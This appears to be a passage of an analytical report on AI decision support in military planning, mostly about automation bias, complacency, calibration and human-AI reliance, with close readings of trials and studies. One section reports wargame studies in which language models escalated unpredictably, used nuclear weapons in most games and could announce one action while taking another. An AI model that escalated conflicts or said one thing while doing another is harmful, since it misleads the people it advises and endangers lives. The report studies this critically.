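DefenseScoop's reporter watched part of the trial and described how developers sat beside the battle managers and revised their tools between 45-minute simulations. The tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message, and the companies struggled to combine data from different sources. This cooperation is a good way to build software, but it makes the final test easier because the developers know what kind of scenario to expect. A stricter test would use a scenario that no developer had seen, written by people who had not helped build the tools.

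In the April trial, crews worked through one scenario without AI, then a similar one with it. With AI they handled twice as many problems and found three times as many valid solutions, but some of the gain may have come from practice on the first scenario. Having half the crews use the AI first could have separated the effect of practice from that of the AI.

### From one step to a whole plan

Building courses of action is only one of 13 steps that the Air Force's planning model requires for an executable plan. If software performed all 13 steps, each with an independent 97 per cent chance of being correct, all 13 would be correct only 67 per cent of the time (0.97 to the power of 13). People or later programs may catch some of the errors, but they may also pass them on.

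In May 2026 the Air Force began testing such sequences. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) describes a trial that linked three tools from different companies. One tool identified objects, the next matched them with weapons or other means, and the last produced courses of action. A captain who took part said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now complete five or six in the same time. The Air Force was still analysing the data and published no figure for the quality of the plans.

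It also did not publish one for the next trial, in July, according to Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. That scenario included sudden changes to the rules of engagement, which set out when forces may open fire. Ohlund said that the work had focused on game theory, the mathematics behind the example of the two routes, and that the trials were moving towards ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". Such problems are closer to real command but harder to score, because judges have to agree on what counts as a good answer before they can say that software gives more of them.

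### Language models in simulated crises

Some researchers have tested language models on even harder decisions, such as whether to escalate a conflict between states. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues simulated eight fictional countries, all run by the same model. On each of 14 turns, every country could negotiate, trade, build up its forces or attack. All five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

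In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues (2024) put a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models that simulated teams of such experts. The models' choices broadly matched the experts' but differed in important details and varied from model to model. Telling a model that its players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change its decisions. A staff that used such a model to play a cautious or reckless enemy leader might therefore get nearly the same opponent either way.

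Newer models still escalate in simulated crises. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategy researcher at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders of nuclear-armed states. A model could announce one action and take another. At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the 21 games. No model chose to surrender or fully accommodate its opponent. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply in games with a deadline.

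The change under a deadline is the most useful result for a military buyer, because it shows that a small difference in the task can produce very different advice. An army that had tested the model only in open-ended games would have thought the model was cautious. The 95 per cent figure is much less informative about real crises. Nobody dies in a simulation, and a model trained on novels and games as well as history may treat it as fiction. The outcome also depends on which actions the researcher allows and how the researcher defines winning. Finally, these models played leaders, whereas a decision support system advises one, and it might give different advice when a staff officer asks it for the risks of each option.

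Such experiments can compare models under identical conditions and show how sensitive the models are to wording, deadlines or an opponent's behaviour, but they can't establish how often a model's advice would start a war. Simulations may become more important to planning. In *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, Losey (2026) reports a senior Air Force official's prediction that AI will transform military war games. If the same model wrote a plan and played the enemy in the game that tested it, the plan could pass because the model had overlooked the same weakness in both roles.

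### Old data and invented facts

Even good software gives bad advice when its information is out of date. Suppose mobile missile launchers stay in one place for 30 minutes on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment. The chance that a launcher is still there t minutes after a sighting is then e^(−t/30), which is 51 per cent after 20 minutes and 14 per cent after an hour. If a map uses the same symbol for a fresh sighting and an hour-old one, a commander cannot see this difference from the symbol, even if the launcher is correctly labelled. Developers can show the age of each report and lower the stated confidence over time, faster for a launcher than for a bridge, which will probably still be there the next day.

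Recent data can also be skewed. CSET notes that commanders struggle to get accurate information about both their own forces and the enemy's. Sensors produce many reports from the places they cover and none from elsewhere, so a model trained on those reports may wrongly predict that the enemy gathers where drones fly.

Language models can fill gaps in the data with invented facts, such as a plausible unit name or fuel figure. CSET warns that they also make up justifications, so asking a model to explain its answer doesn't reliably expose the error. A common remedy is to have the model base its answers on a set of checked documents, as the September trial did with its briefing. Ohlund's team saw no invented facts in that trial, which is encouraging, but the strength of this evidence depends on how many answers they checked. If they checked 100 and found none, the true rate could still be as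 high as 3 per cent. The remedy also doesn't help when the documents are wrong, and it can't stop a model from leaving something out.

### Confidence scores and silent updates

A confidence score may look like a probability of being right when it is something else. Many image classifiers work out a number for each label they know, then convert those numbers into shares that add up to 100 per cent. Suppose a classifier knows only tanks, lorries and artillery, and it receives a picture of a combine harvester. If its numbers for the three labels are 4, 1 and 0, the usual conversion raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each and divides by the total. The tank's share is

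e^4 / (e^4 + e^1 + e^0) = 54.6 / 58.3 = 94 per cent.

The classifier compares "tank" only with its other labels, so the score can be high even when all three are wrong. Engineers can adjust scores to match the error rate on a set of test pictures, but the adjustment holds only while new pictures resemble those in the test. A language model's phrase "highly confident" is even weaker evidence unless someone has counted how often its claims are true when it uses those words.

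Advice can also change because the model has changed. Many language models run on their developers' computers, and a developer can update one without changing its name. The new version may be better on average and still fail at a task the old one did well. Officers who have learned to check for the old version's usual mistakes may miss the new version's. The Air Force wants its tools to be easy to replace, so that it can adopt better ones as they appear. But a new tool that describes targets slightly differently may cause errors in the next tool in the sequence, even if each works well alone.

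A unit can rerun a fixed set of questions after every update to the system to look for changes. This catches large drops in quality more easily than increases in rare errors. If an update doubles the rate of serious mistakes from 1 to 2 per cent, the system will make about four mistakes on a set of 200 questions instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Ten aircraft, each 95 per cent likely to be ready

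A plan that depends on several maintenance forecasts can be much less likely to work than any single forecast suggests. Suppose an attack needs ten aircraft, and the software gives each a 95 per cent chance of being ready in the morning. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten are ready is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. A planning program that treats "95 per cent" as "ready" will present the attack as feasible, even though there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one aircraft will not be ready.

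Spare aircraft help a great deal, but small errors in the forecast do a lot of harm:

| Aircraft assigned | Chance of at least ten ready, if each is 95% likely | If each is really 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 35% |
| 11 | 90% | 70% |
| 12 | 98% | 89% |

Planners need calibrated forecasts even more than mechanics do, because small errors compound when a plan depends on several aircraft. Suppose a model gives each of ten aircraft a 95 per cent chance of being available, but the true chance is 90 per cent. If failures are independent, the chance that all ten are available is about 35 per cent, not the 60 per cent the forecast implies.

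The figures also assume that aircraft fail independently, which is often false. Aircraft on the same base share fuel, mechanics and weather. In the extreme case, one cause, such as contaminated fuel, grounds the whole squadron on 5 per cent of mornings and nothing else ever goes wrong. Each aircraft is still 95 per cent likely to be ready. The chance that all ten are ready rises from 60 to 95 per cent, but on the other 5 per cent of mornings the two spares are grounded as well. A planner would do better to assign some aircraft from another base.

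The same multiplication applies to the other things a plan needs. If the chance of having all ten aircraft is 60 per cent, the chance of suitable weather 80 per cent and the chance that the target is a military depot 70 per cent, the chance of all three is about 34 per cent. A missing aircraft or thick cloud usually delays the attack, but wrongly labelling the target as a depot causes harm when everything else goes to plan and the attack goes ahead.

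## Over-reliance, under-reliance and justified reliance

Justified reliance means following machine advice when it is likely to be right, and checking or rejecting it when it is not. People have to decide before they know the outcome, so an officer will sometimes approve a bad plan despite having good reasons to trust the software, or a good plan despite having bad ones. The table gives examples of justified reliance and of the main ways people depart from it.

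| | Maintenance | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Error of commission: acting on wrong machine advice | A mechanic replaces a sound gearbox because the software flagged it, although a thorough inspection found no damage | An officer approves an attack on a "depot" despite a fresh report that families live there |
| Error of omission: failing to act because the machine gave no alert | A mechanic finds metal chips in the oil but does nothing, because the software raised no alert | An air defence crew ignores a fast, low aircraft because the software has not marked it as a threat |
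| Complacency: checking too seldom | After a year of correct forecasts, a mechanic stops looking at the vibration records | After a month of correct labels, an analyst stops opening the images behind them |
| Algorithm aversion: rejecting advice that deserved to be followed | After one false alarm, a mechanic ignores all alerts, although most have been right | A commander rejects a sound flying schedule because software drew it up |
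| Justified reliance | A mechanic acts on alerts from well-tested software but inspects the part when the readings look odd | A planner accepts the software's fuel calculations but checks the age of its target reports |

### Automation bias or a reasonable mistake

Automation bias can cause errors of commission and omission, but such an error doesn't prove the person was biased. Suppose software identifies depots correctly 90 per cent of the time, and an officer working alone is right 70 per cent of the time. If nothing about a case suggests a mistake, the officer should follow the software. That means accepting 10 wrong labels in every 100, but the officer working alone would get 30 wrong. Similarly, a mechanic who acts on alerts that are right 62 per cent of the time will often remove a sound gearbox without being biased.

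Many studies nevertheless count every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, also defines it this way. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition can lead to a contradiction. When people with AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to have followed its advice too little. Yet most of their mistakes may have come from accepting wrong advice, which the definition counts as following it too much.

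Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. They measure how often a person follows the AI, counting only cases where the two disagree. A person who follows the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker over-relies on it, and one who follows it less often under-relies. Guo and colleagues separately measure how well the person chooses when to follow the AI.

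Suppose an officer and the software disagree about 100 buildings, each of which is either military or civilian. The software is right about 54 of the 60 buildings with clear images, but only 16 of the 40 with blurred ones. An ideal officer would follow the software on the clear images and overrule it on the blurred ones:

| Officer's policy | Share of disagreements in which the software prevails | Correct decisions |
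|---|---|---|
| Follow it on clear images only | 60% | 78 |
| Always follow it | 100% | 70 |
| Follow it on 60 buildings picked at random | 60% | 54 |

Although the officer who always follows the software over-relies on it, that officer still does much better than the one who follows it exactly as often as the ideal officer but in the wrong cases. To judge its staff, an armed force therefore needs to know whether they overrule the software in the right cases, not just how often they overrule it.

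### Complacency and sensible spot checks

Automation bias concerns how much weight people give to a machine's output, while complacency concerns how closely they monitor the machine. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring people's tendency towards complacency, definitions generally require that someone is monitoring an automated system, checks it less often than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result. An analyst who opens every image but trusts the machine's label over what the image shows is therefore biased but not complacent.

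Checking less can be a reasonable use of time rather than complacency. Suppose a missed error costs 50 times as much as a check, and a check always reveals the error. Checking an item is then worthwhile if it has more than a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. If the software's error rate falls from 4 to 1 per cent, a mechanic or analyst can reasonably stop checking everything and concentrate on doubtful cases. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models of attention based on the same principle, in which how much people look at a piece of information depends on its expected value and the effort of getting it. An evaluator has to say how much checking the task deserved before calling someone complacent.

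### Algorithm aversion and deserved distrust

People may have good reason to reject advice, as the crew of the USS Mason did while the algorithms were incorrect. Their distrust would have become algorithm aversion if they had kept ignoring the prompts after seeing good evidence that the corrected software worked. A command staff would show the same aversion if it still refused to use a scheduling program after the program's schedules had been better than its own for months.

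*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate imperfect automated aids, possibly because they expect machines to be perfect and so lose a lot of trust with each error they see. But it also cites research suggesting that aids less than about 70 to 75 per cent reliable can leave people worse off than having no aid.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes in its summary of human-factors research that false alarms are a common reason for ignoring a machine. But ignoring alerts can be a mistake even when most of them are false. Only 14 per cent of the weaker gearbox model's alerts were true, yet they were worth acting on when a failure cost ten times as much as a planned replacement.

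Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment* that a person without automation bias can also be free of aversion to automation.

### Orders to trust the machine

Sometimes an organisation has already decided how much its people should rely on a machine. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 fighters taking off from an aircraft carrier. During the catapult launch, the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle, and pilots keep their hands off the control stick because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy's flight manual states that "the pilot should attempt to remain out of the loop" but should monitor the launch closely. A pilot who follows this rule is not showing automation bias, even if the computer fails one day. The Navy has to justify the rule with evidence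 that the computer does better than pilots.

An organisation can also give such an order without good evidence. Suppose a maintenance command requires mechanics to replace every gearbox the software flags, or a headquarters tells officers to approve every target with a score above 80 per cent. If the software is poor, people will act on many wrong recommendations, and training them to be more sceptical won't help while the rule stands. Kahn and colleagues similarly distinguish human error from procedures that tell operators to carry out recommendations without thinking critically.

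The order may be implicit. If a goal such as the Army's for Maven leaves an officer only 72 seconds per decision, the officer may accept a label just to keep up.

### When a reviewer adds more errors than they remove

A person who reviews a machine's answers can correct some wrong ones but may also overturn some right ones. Let e be the machine's error rate, d the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and r the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The error rate of person and machine together is

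e(1 − d) + (1 − e)r.

Suppose software labels 1,000 buildings as military or civilian and gets 10 per cent wrong. A reviewer corrects 60 of the 100 wrong labels, leaving 40, and wrongly changes 5 per cent of the 900 right ones, adding 45. The total is 85 errors, or 8.5 per cent, so the review helps a little.

Now suppose a new version gets 4 per cent of labels wrong, and the reviewer, who has come to trust it, catches only 30 per cent of its errors. That leaves 28 of the 40 wrong labels. The reviewer also wrongly changes 5 per cent of the 960 correct labels, adding 48 errors. The total is 76 errors, or 7.6 per cent, which is better than before but almost twice the software's own error rate of 4 per cent.

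Most of this damage comes from reviewers changing correct labels, not from reduced vigilance. If the reviewer still caught 60 per cent of the errors, the total error rate would be 6.4 per cent. Even a reviewer who caught every error would leave 4.8 per cent of labels wrong, which is more than the software got wrong on its own. Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more than they introduce, that is, if ed is greater than (1 − e)r. This becomes harder as the software improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct labels that the reviewer might wrongly change.

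The example is somewhat pessimistic because it keeps r at 5 per cent, when a reviewer who trusts the software more will probably also overturn fewer right answers. If r halved along with d, the total would be 5.2 per cent, which is still worse than the software alone.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer checks every answer, that a corrected answer is right, and that all errors are equally harmful. The last assumption is often false in war. Suppose the 1,000 labels all say "military", so that a wrong label left unchanged leads to an attack on a civilian building, while a correct label wrongly changed leads only to a missed target. If a missed target counts as one unit of harm and an attack on a civilian building as ten, the new software's 40 errors do 400 units of harm without review. With review, 28 of those errors remain and 48 correct labels are wrongly changed, so the harm is 28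 × 10 + 48 = 328 units. The reviewer is still worth having, because review reduces the total harm even though it raises the number of errors from 40 to 76.

An experiment with used-car listings provides real values for the formula. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the listed prices were reasonable, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. They chose listings on which the model was right exactly 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only the model's overall advice, while others also saw its explanation, or its separate verdicts on the photographs and the technical details, or both.

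| | e | d | r | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labelling software | 10% | 60% | 5% | 8.5% |
| Improved labelling software | 4% | 30% | 5% | 7.6% |
| Cars, overall advice only | 25% | 44% | 32% | 38% |
| Cars, with separate verdicts and explanations | 25% | 35% | 23% | 33% |

Participants would have made fewer mistakes by always following the model. When they overruled it, they were more than twice as likely to reject a right answer as to correct a wrong one. The extra information reduced total errors, but only because it made people follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong.

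People were particularly willing to follow the model when its verdicts on the photographs and the details agreed. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that agreement was no sign of accuracy, but participants could not have known this, and agreement between separate sources often is a good sign outside such an experiment. Whether a targeting officer should treat agreement between image and radar software as a sign of accuracy depends on how likely the two are to make the same mistake.

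### Why people check accurate software less

Research on automation bias began in aviation, where autopilots and warning systems had turned pilots into monitors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An aid that sometimes fails visibly gives people a reason to keep checking. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes another study in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

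Good software also makes errors rare, and human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output, cites a calculation by Bastani and Cachon that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. It adds that the number of cases can also grow as accuracy improves. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals rise by 50%. Likewise, a headquarters that strikes three times as many targets with half the error rate makes 50% more mistaken strikes.

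Recent work with AI agents shows that people can feel careful and still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code that failed visibly, or code with a hidden defect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. Some had run only generic checks, and others had seen evidence of the defect and misread it. Therefore, even if a log records that an analyst opened an image, the analyst may not have looked for the right thing.

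Medical experiments give some idea of how many errors experts catch. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first 10 suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The second figure for each group is d in the formula.

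Bias only partly explains why the readers followed the wrong suggestions. A system that errs 30 per cent of the time would get ten cases in a row right only about 3 per cent of the time, so the readers had reason to overestimate its accuracy. An army could mislead its own staff in the same way by introducing a system on easy cases. But the mammograms also held evidence against the wrong suggestions, since very experienced readers rated more than twice as many of them correctly as inexperienced readers did.

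Training in AI does not eliminate over-reliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

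The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the gap came from being misled and how much from losing good advice on three cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a study of 223 health professionals that had such a baseline. Wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

### Time pressure and workload

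Researchers disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely more on tools. *Offloading Score* (2026), a paper on measuring reliance, cites seven studies as robust evidence that it does. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, call the findings mixed, since some experiments found that people relied less on automation when time was short.

Their own experiment shows why the answer can depend on the measure. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved performance overall, but wrong advice also overturned initially correct estimates at a rate of about 7 per cent. Time limits did not make this more common, but they made the experts rely more on the AI and left the final answer further from the truth when wrong advice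 overturned a correct estimate.

People can be justified in relying more on advice when time is short, because their own judgement usually gets worse. In this experiment, the AI reduced the harm that time pressure did to the experts' performance. Reliance becomes over-reliance when people give the advice more weight than the difference in accuracy between the advice and their own judgement warrants.

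People's reliance on AI may also depend on whether they see its answer before or after making their own decision. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI in emergency medicine, describes an experiment in which people decided for themselves before seeing the AI's decision. Those with more time were more likely to switch to the AI's answer. Time pressure may therefore make people stick with whatever answer came first. If so, a rushed analyst would be more likely to accept the software's label if it was already on the map, but more likely to keep their own judgement if they had assessed the image before seeing the label.

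More time does not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, so d and r both rose. People facing higher stakes took longer and tended to follow wrong advice more often, although the difference between high and low stakes was not statistically significant. Officers may therefore not judge software any better just because lives depend on the decision.

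Heavy workload makes automation bias worse, according to Lyell and Coiera's review, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises it. But the bias also occurs when people have only one task, so relieving an analyst of other duties won't remove it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* says that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. This is a particular problem for courses of action, because checking a plan can take as long as writing one.

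### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

On average, people working with AI do better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring systems. People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below the better of people alone and AI alone.

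The result depended heavily on which was better. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one team's research:

| Share correct | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
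| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one, for example, have little basis for overruling the AI's judgement. If the same holds in armed forces, experienced officers may benefit most from software that performs worse than they do. People who check the software's output may do the most harm where it performs much better than they do.

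*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers a mathematical reason. In its model, an ideal reviewer always adds something by using only the information that the AI lacks. Real people tend to ignore the overlap between their information and the AI's. If an analyst and a classifier have studied the same blurred photograph, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the blur may have misled both. In the model, when people neglect this overlap, the AI does better alone once its ability passes a certain level.

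These averages may not apply to choosing a course of action. The combination of human and AI did worst when people chose from fixed options and somewhat better when they created something, such as text or images, although the gain on creative tasks could have been due to chance. Commanders often do some of both, because they amend a plan instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested a similar choice, in which participants selected a combination of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with a life-threatening reaction to infection. Participants were about as likely to choose a treatment the AI had mentioned when its advice was poor as when it was good. But they were selective about moving to a neighbouring treatment, which helped preserve the quality of their decisions when the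 advice was poor.

The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The human–AI combination scored 0.12 above the better of the two alone with this feedback and 0.17 below without it, though neither figure differs clearly from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers, with the combination scoring 0.30 above with feedback and 0.31 below without.

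None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. If feedback is the cause, mechanics can learn when to trust their software more easily than commanders can, because mechanics usually find out when it was wrong and commanders often do not.

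## Experiments on how military users treat machine advice

The experiments on reliance described so far mostly tested doctors, programmers and members of the public. Kahn and colleagues tested cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians of a similar age. The researchers suggest that military education is part of the reason. The difference looks real, but the study can't establish that military education caused it.

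### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Participants compared an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft was hidden.

After their first answer, participants usually received advice and could keep their answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing testing", and whether its advice was right or wrong. In about one round in nine, participants heard that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

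In May 2025, the researchers invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations to take a survey, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. These people had done the same task in 2022, as part of a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries.

Kahn and colleagues counted errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves. Cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0 per cent.

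### One count, three error rates

The paper also gives higher error rates from a statistical model, 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, mainly because the model covers only rounds with wrong advice. The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice. In about half of these the advice was right and could not mislead anyone, so leaving out those rounds roughly doubles the rates. The model also adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

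Even the higher rates include rounds in which the AI could not have misled anyone, because the participant had already given the same wrong answer. The paper does not report how many there were, but the practice scores allow a rough estimate. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and civilians 52 per cent. If their first answers in the test were equally accurate, the counts are:

| Rounds included | Cadets misled | Civilians misled |
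|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Wrong advice only | 20 of about 258 (8%) | 143 of about 796 (18%) |
| Wrong advice after a right first answer | 20 of about 199 (10%) | 143 of about 414 (35%) |

The last row comes closest to showing how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement, which is what a commander would want to know. It is only an estimate, because time limits probably made first answers less accurate than in practice. But it suggests the gap between cadets and civilians may be wider than the published rates imply.

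### Did people reject nearly all the right advice?

Kahn and colleagues report that participants rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. They count such rejections in 44.4 per cent of rounds for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians, and conclude that the two groups were equally prone to algorithm aversion. But the advice was correct in only about half the rounds, so these figures would mean that participants rejected about nine in ten pieces of correct advice.

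This is probably because the researchers count people as following advice only if they switch their answer to match it. A cadet who first answered "enemy", was told "enemy" and kept that answer would then count as having rejected the advice. The paper describes limiting the analysis to advice that contradicted the first answer, but the totals don't fit this. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should be about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to leave out almost none.

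The practice scores again allow a rough correction. If cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, correct advice contradicted them in only about 59 rounds. They could have rejected correct advice in at most 11 per cent of all rounds, not 44 per cent. For civilians the limit is about 24 per cent. Cadets may therefore have been less averse to AI than civilians, and the finding that the groups were equal is unreliable. The researchers also warn that people may have kept their answers because they trusted their own judgement, not because they distrusted the AI.

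The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how often people changed their answers, whatever the advice. Its tables give 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians, while its text gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent, with no explanation. The actual rates are therefore uncertain, but in both sets of figures cadets switched roughly 40 per cent less often than civilians.

By the lower set of figures, cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. Whether it was described as a human or an AI made little difference to them. Neither description clearly affected the matched civilians. Paying attention to testing is sensible, and Kahn and colleagues see it as a sign of well-judged trust, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to the accuracy of the advice. Cadets relied more on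 an adviser because of a claim they could not check, so an armed force that calls its software "extensively tested" without good evidence could encourage over-reliance.

### Is military training the reason?

West Point teaches all its cadets something about AI. It also chose people and machines as its academic theme for 2024–25, a decision that Defense One (2026) links to the arrival of large language models such as ChatGPT. Kahn and colleagues think this education makes appropriate use of AI more likely, but acknowledge they can't prove it.

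Skill at the task could also explain the result. The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, about what guessing between two answers would produce. If they were guessing, they lost nothing by following advice that might be better than chance. The cadets had good reason to rely on their own judgement.

The cadets still made significantly fewer errors after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores. But five practice rounds are a poor measure of skill. Someone who guesses every time has a 50 per cent chance of getting at least three right and a 19 per cent chance of getting at least four, so the adjustment probably removes only part of the effect of skill.

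The model showed no clear link between a person's background in AI and how often they followed wrong advice, so it doesn't support the idea that AI lessons protected the cadets. But the two groups together made only 163 such errors, so a modest effect might have gone undetected. General military training or practice in making decisions could have helped instead.

The groups also differed before any training. West Point selects its students, and careful people may be more likely to apply and get in. Among the cadets, 72 per cent were male, compared with 43 per cent of the civilians, and more of the cadets had studied science or engineering. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries.

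The three-year gap between the surveys makes the comparison more doubtful. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on familiarity with technology, and that most people's knowledge of AI had not changed much. But they accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI comes from the spread of AI tools since 2022. Surveying American university students in the same month as the cadets would have removed this problem. To test the effect of training, West Point could randomly assign new cadets to take an AI course before or after the experiment.

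The experiment also favoured cadets who were reluctant to switch answers. With only two possible answers, advice that is right half the time carries no information, so ignoring all of it would not have lowered a cadet's expected score. If the AI had been right 90 per cent of the time, cadets who kept to their own answers, which were right 77 per cent of the time, would have done worse than those who always followed it. The results show that cadets were harder to mislead, but not that they would make good use of an accurate system.

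The experiment also did not measure errors of omission. In rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on, so the design could not show whether they overlooked something because the machine gave no advice. Mistakes had no consequences, as cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the course simply for completing the survey.

### When a little knowledge increases reliance

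In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn used a 2022 survey to study how people's background in AI affects their reliance on it. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They gave each person a score from 0 to 1 for their background in AI, based on two quiz questions, exposure to news and conversation about AI, programming experience and use of AI products. Only 25 people answered both quiz questions fully correctly.

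People with the lowest scores for background in AI changed their answers after 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with some background, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest scores. When people were grouped only by familiarity with AI, meaning having heard or read about it, the rate rose more steeply, from 19 to 29 per cent, before falling to 22 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

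The evidence that switching rises with AI background is better than the evidence that it then falls. According to the published coefficients, the fitted curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, and three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so for most of them more background in AI went with more switching. The 16 per cent seems to be the model's prediction for a score of 1, which nobody reached. Near the highest actual scores, the curve gives about 19 per cent. The raw averages also fell among the higher scorers, so the fall may be real, but the survey included too few experts to measure it well.

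Horowitz and Kahn counted a switch to the right answer the same as a switch to the wrong one, so more switching does not necessarily mean over-reliance. Among people with the lowest practice scores, accuracy when the AI suggested a correction rose with background in AI, from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

A short introduction to AI might make military staff more willing to follow software without making them better at spotting its mistakes. The survey can't confirm this, because it compared different people rather than following the same people through a course. An armed force could check by testing whether staff catch planted errors before and after training, instead of asking whether they feel more confident.

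The adviser's description mattered less than might be expected. People switched most often when the adviser was described as a well-tested human analyst, but they preferred the AI when the adviser was described as still being tested. Among people who received AI advice, describing the AI as well tested raised the switching rate by less than 2 percentage points, and this increase came mostly from people who already trusted AI. Those who distrusted it paid little attention to how well tested it was, which suggests that test results alone may not persuade sceptical staff.

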